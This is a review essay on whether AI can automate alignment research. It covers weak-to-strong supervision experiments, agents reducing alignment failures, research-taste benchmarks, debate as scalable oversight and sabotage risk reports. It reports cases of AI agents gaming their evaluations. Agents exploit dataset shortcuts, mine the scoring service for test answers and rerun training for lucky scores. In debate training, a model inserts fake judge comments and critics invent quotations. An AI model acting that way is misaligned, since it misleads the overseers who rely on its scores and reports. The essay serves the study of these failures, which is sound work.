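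In the main experiment, the teacher had about 0.5 billion parameters and the student about 4 billion, and both had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. In the example above, a PGR of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6%, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

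The agents had some advantages over the two researchers. They worked for a combined 800 hours and could invent methods, while the researchers tuned known ones. They could also submit predictions for scoring without limit. Wen and colleagues concede that this made the test set more like data for developing a method than data for testing it, because an agent that tries enough variations will get some high scores by luck.

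They therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, recognising correct solutions to maths and programming problems. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. The best method worked on both tasks, and the other only on maths. So the 0.97 wasn't just luck, although the gain on the original task may be exaggerated.

People also made some of the research decisions. The researchers assigned each agent a different broad direction to start from. When the agents chose their own directions, they quickly concentrated on a few ideas and made slower progress.

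Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They didn't try the method that had reached 0.97, so nobody knows how it would have done. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out the model's own judgments well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. Even so, an assessor who had seen only the 0.78 would probably have expected a larger improvement.

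### What the score missed

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the maths task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they could label solutions without learning anything from the weak teacher. On the programming task, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. They also ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.

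Some agents picked whichever training runs had been lucky, and some used the scoring service to work out a few of the test answers. None of the researchers had predicted this, although they had worked hard to remove such shortcuts. When they patched the environment, the agents found new shortcuts.

As with cheating on coding tests, the score alone doesn't reveal a shortcut. Testing on harder questions from the same subject didn't always reveal one either, because some of the patterns held there too, so someone had to read what the agents had done. Wen and colleagues say they understood and checked the agents' ideas in far less time than they would have needed to come up with them. Leike was counting on this asymmetry between generation and verification.

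The researchers don't expect this to last if developers reward agents only for their scores. An agent might then find a method that works for reasons nobody can follow. They already describe one of the agents' ideas as alien, though they could still understand it. It selects training examples using four signals, including how well the weak teacher's label fits patterns inside the strong model. The researchers suggest training future agents to keep their work legible.

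### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the same approach to problems closer to everyday safety work. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and invented facts.

Each kind of behaviour had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

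share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, while one that closes half of the gap on all three scores 0.5. This makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a single benchmark. When the researchers let agents optimise only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

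The benchmarks measured narrower things than their names suggest. The deception benchmarks tested whether a model under pressure would state something it otherwise treated as false. The flattery benchmarks tested whether a model would give up a correct answer when the user disagreed. Some benchmarks scored answers by a fixed rule, and others used an AI judge.

Chen and colleagues ran two further checks. In the first, the leading method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The second was an audit with a tool called Petri, in which one AI system invents a scenario and talks to the model for up to five turns, and a judge scores the worst thing the model does. The new methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison. The audits are the better evidence, because nobody had used them to choose the methods. But Claude Sonnet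 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so the audits could have missed a type of bad behaviour that it tends to overlook.

The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the check had so few test questions that it could only detect falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten of the final methods, including falls of between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them, and these methods still passed. As Chen and colleagues say, passing the check rules out a collapse in the model's abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

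Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research proposed methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours each. For each failure, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. In a fairer test of human judgment, 30 new runs that started from the human proposals did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Human direction seems to add little on problems like these, where agents can try an idea and see its score in half an hour.

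A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents tried. In most of these cases, the agent had retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, though the monitor could have missed other cheating.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, while the released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full safety training. This time, however, the agent was optimising for the audit itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the earlier audit results.

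Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these evaluations are all proxies for how a model would behave in real use. Their agents also need a benchmark to work on, and there are no benchmarks for failures that nobody has noticed.

### How well models choose experiments

A score can also help measure research judgment more directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated choosing experiments from carrying them out. In each of eight machine-learning tasks, either a model or a human expert decided what to try next, and the same AI coding agent carried it out. The study compared how much computing time the models and the experts needed to reach a given score.

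The best expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to get equally good results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A typical run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

These tasks may make the models look better than they would in real research, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed them to be easy to verify, and scoring a result typically took less than ten minutes. They repeated the experiment on four tasks without telling the models how the results would be scored, and Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. The experts had known the scoring rule, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with experts who hadn't. With only four tasks, the fall could also be due to chance.

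The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This is less serious in a benchmark, where the final score will correct some of the mistakes, than when the result will support a safety claim and nobody plans to repeat the work.

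Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant a problem to solve, so their results don't show how well models choose problems.

### Judging research proposals

No score can show whether a proposal is worth pursuing before anyone has done the work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers do.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals in response to 45 questions, three for each. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a safety evaluation hadn't been designed to test. Ten people with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them judged each set of three, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They spent about six minutes per proposal working alone and another four in discussion.

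Baig and colleagues checked whether the judgments were reliable by measuring how often each person's preferences matched those of the two people in the other pair. Someone choosing at random would match 50% of the time.

| Confidence of the person judging | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

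Across all judgments, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, and discussion didn't help. Agreement improved only on judgments that people were strongly confident in after discussion. Talking may have corrected some mistakes, or it may have helped people recognise which of their opinions were well founded. Averaging the two partners' original scores didn't raise agreement, so the conversation itself seems to have helped. There were few strong judgments, though, with only 65 comparisons after discussion.

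Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from the judgments most likely to be reliable. They kept a pair of proposals only if one person was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

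The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answer 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, someone guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even this result is barely better than chance. Most of the other models did no better than guessing.

Part of the reason is that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. When the researchers hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. A developer might be able to fix this fairly easily, so the 60% may reflect how the models read the task as much as it reflects their judgment.

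The comparison with people is also uneven. The 77% comes from people who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, which the models did not do. Both figures also apply only to pairs that one person found clear-cut, and the human researchers had barely agreed on typical pairs.

### Why agreement is not truth

Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so nobody knows which were good. The benchmark measures whether a model agrees with researchers, who can be wrong even when they agree with each other.

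A short calculation shows how little an agreement rate reveals on its own. Suppose two people each pick the better proposal with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two researchers agree 77% of the time, each could be right 87% of the time or, equally, only 13%, since two people who are usually wrong in the same way also agree. Assuming the higher figure would be reasonable in a field with a long record of success. But AI safety is young, and the ten researchers came from only two organisations, so they may share untested assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues' example of the aether shows that a whole field can share an untested assumption for decades.

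Judging from the recorded discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new problems. Another 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and 17% from someone misreading the proposal. More careful reading would prevent the misreadings, and experiments could in principle settle the disagreements about facts. Differences in what people value might remain even if everyone knew how each project would turn out.

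Peer review has similar problems with finished papers. The 77% agreement that Leike found encouraging comes from an experiment that NeurIPS ran in 2021. In a similar experiment in 2014, the committees agreed on about 74% of papers. But if two committees disagree on 23% of papers, the papers that each accepts and the other rejects make up about 11.5% of all submissions. At a conference that accepts a quarter of submissions, that is nearly half of the accepted papers. Reviewers do better than the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study did on unfiltered pairs of proposals, perhaps because a finished paper has results to look at.

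Human judges also don't reliably notice when an AI system's work is weak, or that an AI system produced it. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written research proposals in a real selection round without telling the judges. One came last, the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody realised that a model had written them. Two proposals are only an anecdote, but they suggest that models can write proposals of average quality if people first pick the best two from 40.

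In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents complete research on two questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers. Those scientists were unusually well qualified to judge, though they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed.

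Other researchers have tried to use the behavior of a whole field as the standard instead of a few people's opinions. *TastyBench* measures whether models can predict how quickly papers will gather citations, which its creators suspect is a flawed proxy. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models the research literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models proposed similar topics and methods but rarely the same specific approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals were AI-written rated the models' proposals below the real 2026 papers, especially on how likely they were to succeed. Because the automatic comparison is still with what researchers chose to do, a model that had a better idea than anyone in the field would score lower for it. However, the experts gave their lowest ratings to the proposals that no human paper resembled.

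### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people judge it. This division offers a way to predict which research people will be able to evaluate.

- In "number-go-up" research, they ask whether a clear measurement improved.
- In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what it predicts.
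- In conceptual research, they can't use experiments or formal proofs to settle the question, so they have to think and argue about it.

He is most optimistic about the first kind and fairly optimistic about the second. People have a good record of evaluating biology and physics, which he attributes to experiments that can prove an idea wrong and mathematics that others can check. Where these are weaker, progress seems slower. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to living brains, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Researchers who study AI models are better off than either, because they can examine a model's internals and rerun an experiment as often as they like.

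Conceptual research includes philosophy, predictions about the distant future, and some safety research, such as working out how a future system might deceive its developers. Carlsmith thinks people have a poor record of evaluating it, since experts still disagree about many of the same questions after centuries. Research belongs in this category because of how people can check it, not how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity took deep thought, but it counts as normal science because it made predictions that astronomers could test. Research can also change category. People once discussed deceptive AI systems only in theory, and now they run experiments on them.

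The studies of automated researchers mostly support his optimism about research with a clear measurement. Agents found methods that beat the human methods they were compared with, and most of the gains held up on new tests. But the studies also show that such research still needs judgment. Someone had to notice that agents were exploiting patterns in the maths data, and someone has to decide whether a lower score on a deception benchmark makes a model safer to use.

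TASTE is harder to reconcile with the division. Its proposals were for experiments on AI models, which Carlsmith would count as normal science, yet experienced researchers agreed on them no more often than chance. This is probably because an experiment has no results to agree about until someone runs it. Before then, people choosing between two proposals have to predict what will happen and decide how much it would matter, which they can only do by thinking and arguing. The same project can therefore need conceptual judgment when a developer decides whether to fund it, and be much easier to evaluate a year later.

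A single finding can also involve both normal science and conceptual research. Anyone with enough computing power can check that a small model behaves deceptively after a certain kind of training. Nobody can test what this implies for a much larger model until that model exists, and a developer may need the answer before building it. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk.

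His plan is to automate the experimental research first and use it to get better at evaluating the rest. For example, researchers could run Leike's test with planted flaws on philosophical arguments. They could also hide recent events from a model and test how well it predicts them. Neither experiment would show directly that a model is right about the risks from future AI systems, but a method that worked on many such tests would deserve more trust than an untested one.

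He also points out that people judge research partly by what they know about the researcher, usually including whether the researcher is trying to get the right answer. A reviewer who trusts a colleague's honesty only has to look for honest mistakes. Trusting an AI system in this way would depend on the claim that it has no hidden goal, which is even harder to verify. Mistakes may also do more harm in safety research. If an AI system gives bad advice on making a model more capable, the developer usually loses some time and computing power and can try again. A mistake in a safety case might not be found until the system has done serious harm.

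### Small decisions inside measurable research

Leike, who now works at Anthropic, is less worried about research taste. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on getting models to do hard fuzzy tasks, which include automated alignment research. But he thinks much of this research can be made measurable. PGR can track progress on training strong models with weak teachers, and automated audits can track how well released models behave. He adds that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time, so AI systems could speed up the work enormously while people keep making those decisions.

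However, the time spent on a decision is a poor guide to how much it matters. A team might spend an afternoon choosing a project and six months carrying it out, and if the choice was bad, most of the six months are wasted. Leike suggests that AI systems could compensate for poor taste by trying many more ideas, including ones a person with good taste would reject, and then filtering the results. This works when a score is enough to filter them, as it was for Wen and colleagues' agents. Otherwise someone still needs good taste to decide which results are interesting.

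A commenter on the post raised a different objection, that nobody can separate the fuzzy decisions from the rest of the work. Even a model that only writes code for an experiment decides what to plot, which patterns to mention and how to organise the program. A reviewer would have to check all these decisions to be sure none was misleading. If one model does most of a field's research, the same mistake could also turn up in many studies. Leike replied that most of these decisions arguably don't matter much, and that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time.

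Both could be right. Suppose a study involves 200 small decisions, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong in a way that changes the conclusion. Almost none of them matter, as Leike says. But the chance that at least one has gone wrong is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, and a reviewer who rechecks 20 at random has a 10% chance of checking any particular one. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. But the models did not repeat their experiments, and that is at least one small decision that can easily change a conclusion.

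Leike's answer is strongest when people can test the conclusion without retracing the work. If an agent claims that a training method makes models more honest, another team can train a new model and measure its honesty, and a badly chosen plot in the agent's work won't affect what they find. Replication wouldn't help much with a claim that a safety problem is unimportant, because a second team could repeat the experiments perfectly and still share the agent's mistaken view of what they imply.

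Anyone who can run a program on fresh data can check whether a method improves a score, which is far easier than inventing the method. Telling whether the score reflects a real improvement takes a competent researcher, who can read the method and recognise a shortcut even if they couldn't have thought of either. Judging a proposal before anyone has tried it takes less time than writing it or carrying it out, but nobody has shown that these quick judgments are right, and even experienced researchers often disagree. The same is true of deciding what a result means for systems that don't exist yet. Both kinds of judgment require an assessor who is at least as good a researcher as the one who did the work, and even that assessor can't be sure of being right.

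## Whether debate lets a weaker judge decide

Someone who can't judge a whole research result may still be able to judge one small step of it. Debate is the best-developed attempt to use this. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question until their disagreement narrows to a point that a weaker judge can settle. If the system with the wrong answer reliably loses, developers could use debate to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

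### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides who won. Developers train both agents to win, and one agent's win counts as the other's loss.

One of their examples is counting the prime numbers from 1 to 1,024. There are 172, but suppose Alice says 173. The judge can test whether a number is prime but doesn't have time to test all 1,024.

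1. Bob says Alice is wrong, so she has to give a count for each half of the range. She says 97 for 1 to 512 and 76 for 513 to 1,024. The judge checks that these add up to 173.
2. Bob knows that the second count should be 75, so he challenges it. Alice has to split that half in two and give a count for each part.
3. They continue until, after ten halvings, Alice is left claiming that a single number is prime, say 1,023.
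4. The judge divides 1,023 by 3, gets 341, and rules for Bob.

If Alice had said 172 and told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no false count to challenge. The judge only does ten additions and tests one number. For primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 100 halvings would replace roughly 10³⁰ tests. The debaters do the hard part, because Bob has to know the true counts to pick a half where Alice's count is false.

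*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to ordinary work. One system writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the second challenges the step that calls a software library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the company uses, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

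The judge also must not decide too early. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the objection would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. The debate should end only when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

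### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues also worked out how much debate could add in principle. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, H. If one agent gives an answer x to a question q and the judge checks it, the judge can settle questions of the form

∃x H(q, x)

These are the problems in NP, such as satisfiability. If Bob can reply with a statement y, the judge can settle questions of the form

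∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that Alice can say something to which Bob has no good reply. Every further statement adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

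The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, no matter how much computation that takes, and that the judge never misjudges the final exchange. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. For human judges, they rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say needs testing in each setting.

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. The researchers say debate needs evidence like this. For example, debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

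### The first experiments with language models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as genuine or not. Each debate lasted three rounds, with a limit of 900 words in total. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single model arguing for an answer that is wrong half the time.

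| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story got 92.5% right, so debate closed much of the gap. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping those that a model preferred. This made the judge more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. Better arguments apparently helped the truthful side more, as long as the other side was there to answer.

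Khan and colleagues say that without the program that checked quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. The judges also read the whole debate, whereas in the original proposal they should only need to judge one part of it. The high accuracy is therefore evidence for a looser kind of debate than the one in the complexity result.

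In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried debate on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Against a judge answering alone, a harder comparison, debate was clearly better only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. Even then, it was no better than letting the judge read the article. When the debaters and the judge could all see everything, debate helped a little or not at all.

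They also let a model choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the model had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In debate, the judge accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. This makes debate better for judging safety claims if accepting a dangerous system does more harm than rejecting a safe one.

### A growing gap between judge and debaters

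*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how oversight changes as the overseen system gets stronger. It treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and measures ability with Elo ratings, as in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1 point in 11 games.

They used these measurements to estimate how well oversight would work in stages, where each model that passes its check oversees a stronger one, as in Leike's levels of assistance. Across a total gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% for a game about backdoors in code, and 9.4% for a war game. The estimates were lower for stronger systems.

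Working in stages makes each gap smaller, but every stage has to succeed. If five stages each work 90% of the time and their failures are independent, all five succeed only 59% of the time. Debate did much better than the other games, but a method that fails almost half the time couldn't by itself support a claim about a serious danger. The exact rates may not carry over to real oversight, because they come from only four games.

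### What newer models have changed

Debate can now help AI judges even when they see everything the debaters see. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of newer models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model decided whether it was correct. The critic could say what it believed instead of defending an assigned side.

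Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages their performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, which judges in the three pairs that improved accepted 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

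In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions make sense, because a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to add, and unless the judge checks the critic's claims, it is only choosing whom to believe.

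Developers want to use debate for training, where it faces a harder test because the models adapt to the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model that stayed fixed during training. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a critic tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. The solution's writer was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that accepted the solution, and the critic with the remaining share.

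Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge into its solutions. By the time training was 60% complete, it did this in almost every solution. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between those two.

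But the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early experiments, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. With a weakened judge, it routinely invented quotations from the solution. The researchers think debate training will probably teach debaters to fool the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. A word limit is a crude way to do this, since some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

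Elasky and colleagues found that one critique was about as useful as a longer exchange between the debaters. Kenton and Janzer's team found the same with their usual judge, but when they made the judge weaker, a reply to the critic helped. Extra rounds may therefore matter most when the judge can't work out the answer alone.

### Human judges

Two studies from October 2026 tested debate on people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a mistaken view of the topic. After participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy didn't help. When several people judged each debate and the researchers weighted their votes,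 accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These are real improvements, but someone guessing between two answers would be right half the time. Khan and colleagues' human judges did far better, probably in part because they had practised and could rely on verified quotations. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

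Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily style can sway people. 369 people read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, without changing the evidence in the story. The tricks shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

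The shift might be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. The tricks might also partly cancel out if both sides used them. But a system trained to win debates would be rewarded for finding the tricks that work best, and it could try many more than four.

### An error that nobody can find

A judge who never misjudges a step can still reach the wrong verdict if the debaters can't find the false one. Suppose Alice gives an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Bob knows that her conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is false. If he picks one at random, there is a 99.9% chance that it is true, in which case the judge rules for Alice.

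The judge can't fix this by believing Bob whenever he says there is an error somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a good argument.

This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with another question about primes, which is whether the product of two very large primes is itself prime. A quick test can show that it isn't, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice can still argue that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. Whichever range Bob challenges, Alice divides it again, and he still can't tell which part, if any, contains a factor.

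(Here the judge could just run the quick test. The problem is more serious when Bob's reason for doubting the conclusion is something the judge can't check.)

The complexity result avoids this problem by assuming that Bob has unlimited computing power, so he can always find the factor, but real debaters can't. Obfuscated arguments also came up in earlier debate experiments without anyone planning them, so a system might learn to use them just because they win.

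One earlier solution was to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. But this gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that most of the argument never has to be written out.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to let Bob, the estimator, say how likely each step is to be right, so that he doesn't have to find the false one. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. A human judge decides whether the last claim is true.

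In the example with 1,000 steps, Bob says at the start that Alice's conclusion is false. Suppose she divides her argument into ten blocks of 100 steps. Bob doesn't know which block contains the error, so he gives each a 90% chance of being sound. Alice picks one and divides it into blocks of ten steps, and he gives each of those a 99% chance. When she reaches single steps, he gives each one a 99.9% chance.

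If Alice says that 99.9% is too low for a particular step, the last part of her reward is

(1 if the step is true, 0 if it is false) − 0.999

Alice gains 0.001 if the step is true and loses 0.999 if it is false. Since she doesn't know where the error is either, her expected gain is 0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999, which is zero. Hiding the error no longer helps her, because she can gain only if she knows something that Bob's probabilities leave out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that keep a dishonest Alice from gaining much on average, without using much more computing power than she does.

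An honest Alice can win only under two conditions. She must be able to answer every smaller claim that comes up. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. In symbols, if each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose a claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Then ρ is 4, however many studies there are. But if a conclusion needs all of 1,000 steps to be right, ρ is 1,000, and a 0.1% doubt about each step could be enough to overturn it. Bob can defeat such an argument by expressing a small doubt about everything, even if the argument is correct.

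The method therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. Alice can prevent this if she finds another argument that is stable. In code review, for example, she could supply enough tests to make a convincing case even if Bob doubts any one of them. For some true claims, she may not be able to find a stable argument.

The proof also guarantees correct answers only if training reaches a particular kind of equilibrium, and it assumes that the human judge is right about the final claim. Each extra part into which Alice divides a claim multiplies the computing power that the proof allows Bob by about eight, so she can divide it into only a few parts at a time. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected it, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

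### Steps that a judge can check and steps that need judgment

Debate suits claims that break down into facts the judge can look up or test, such as what a function returns for a given input, whether a quotation appears in a text or which version of a library a machine runs. Claims about code, mathematics and sandbox configuration often break down this way, though the debaters still have to find the fact that settles the dispute.

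Other claims break into smaller questions that are still hard, such as what an experiment on a deliberately flawed model shows about the next AI system. Debaters could narrow a long safety argument to that question, but the judge would still have to answer it. If experts tend to make the same mistake about it, the side arguing for the mistaken answer will win. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods assume one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly.

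Breaking the claim into smaller questions can still help if they are easier than the original one, but nobody knows how often that is true in safety research. Combining the answers is also difficult when they share assumptions. The experiments don't settle whether debate lets a weaker judge decide, because most of them used questions with known answers so that researchers could score the judges. Kenton and Janzer's team warns that when there is no objective answer, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one.

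When a debate comes down to a fact, checking that fact is far easier than producing the answer or finding its flaw. The judge only has to be able to test the fact and disciplined enough to ignore everything else, but the opposing debater has to be capable enough to find the flaw. When a debate comes down to what an experiment means or whether an outcome counts as harm, the judge has to be an expert on that question, and debate can't correct a mistake that experts share.

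## Combining the evidence into one verdict on a system

A debate can settle one disputed fact at a time, but someone deciding whether to deploy a system needs a verdict on the whole system. They may have test scores, a report on the sandbox, audit results and several experts' opinions, and must turn all of this into a yes or a no. Bowkis and colleagues call this combined verdict an overall safety assessment. It can be wrong even if every piece of evidence is sound, because the pieces may measure the wrong thing or share a mistaken assumption.

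### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic published its first verdict of this kind in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the models the company had deployed by that summer would, acting on their own, contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Two colleagues at Anthropic reviewed the report, as did METR, an outside organization.

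In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the report's conclusion and said that Anthropic had let it read drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public version left out. Anyone with both versions can find the deletions, but only someone who understands the argument can tell whether a deletion weakens it.

Anthropic's next report of this kind, on Claude Opus 4.6, was still changing while METR reviewed it. METR (2026) wrote separate reviews of the version dated 11 February and a version it received on 3 March. It published both reviews on 12 March, when it still expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version. It promised a further review if that update contained anything that materially affected its opinions. In both reviews, METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis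 would improve the report in some places. METR (2026) also wrote two reviews of another Anthropic report's section on the risks of models automating research.

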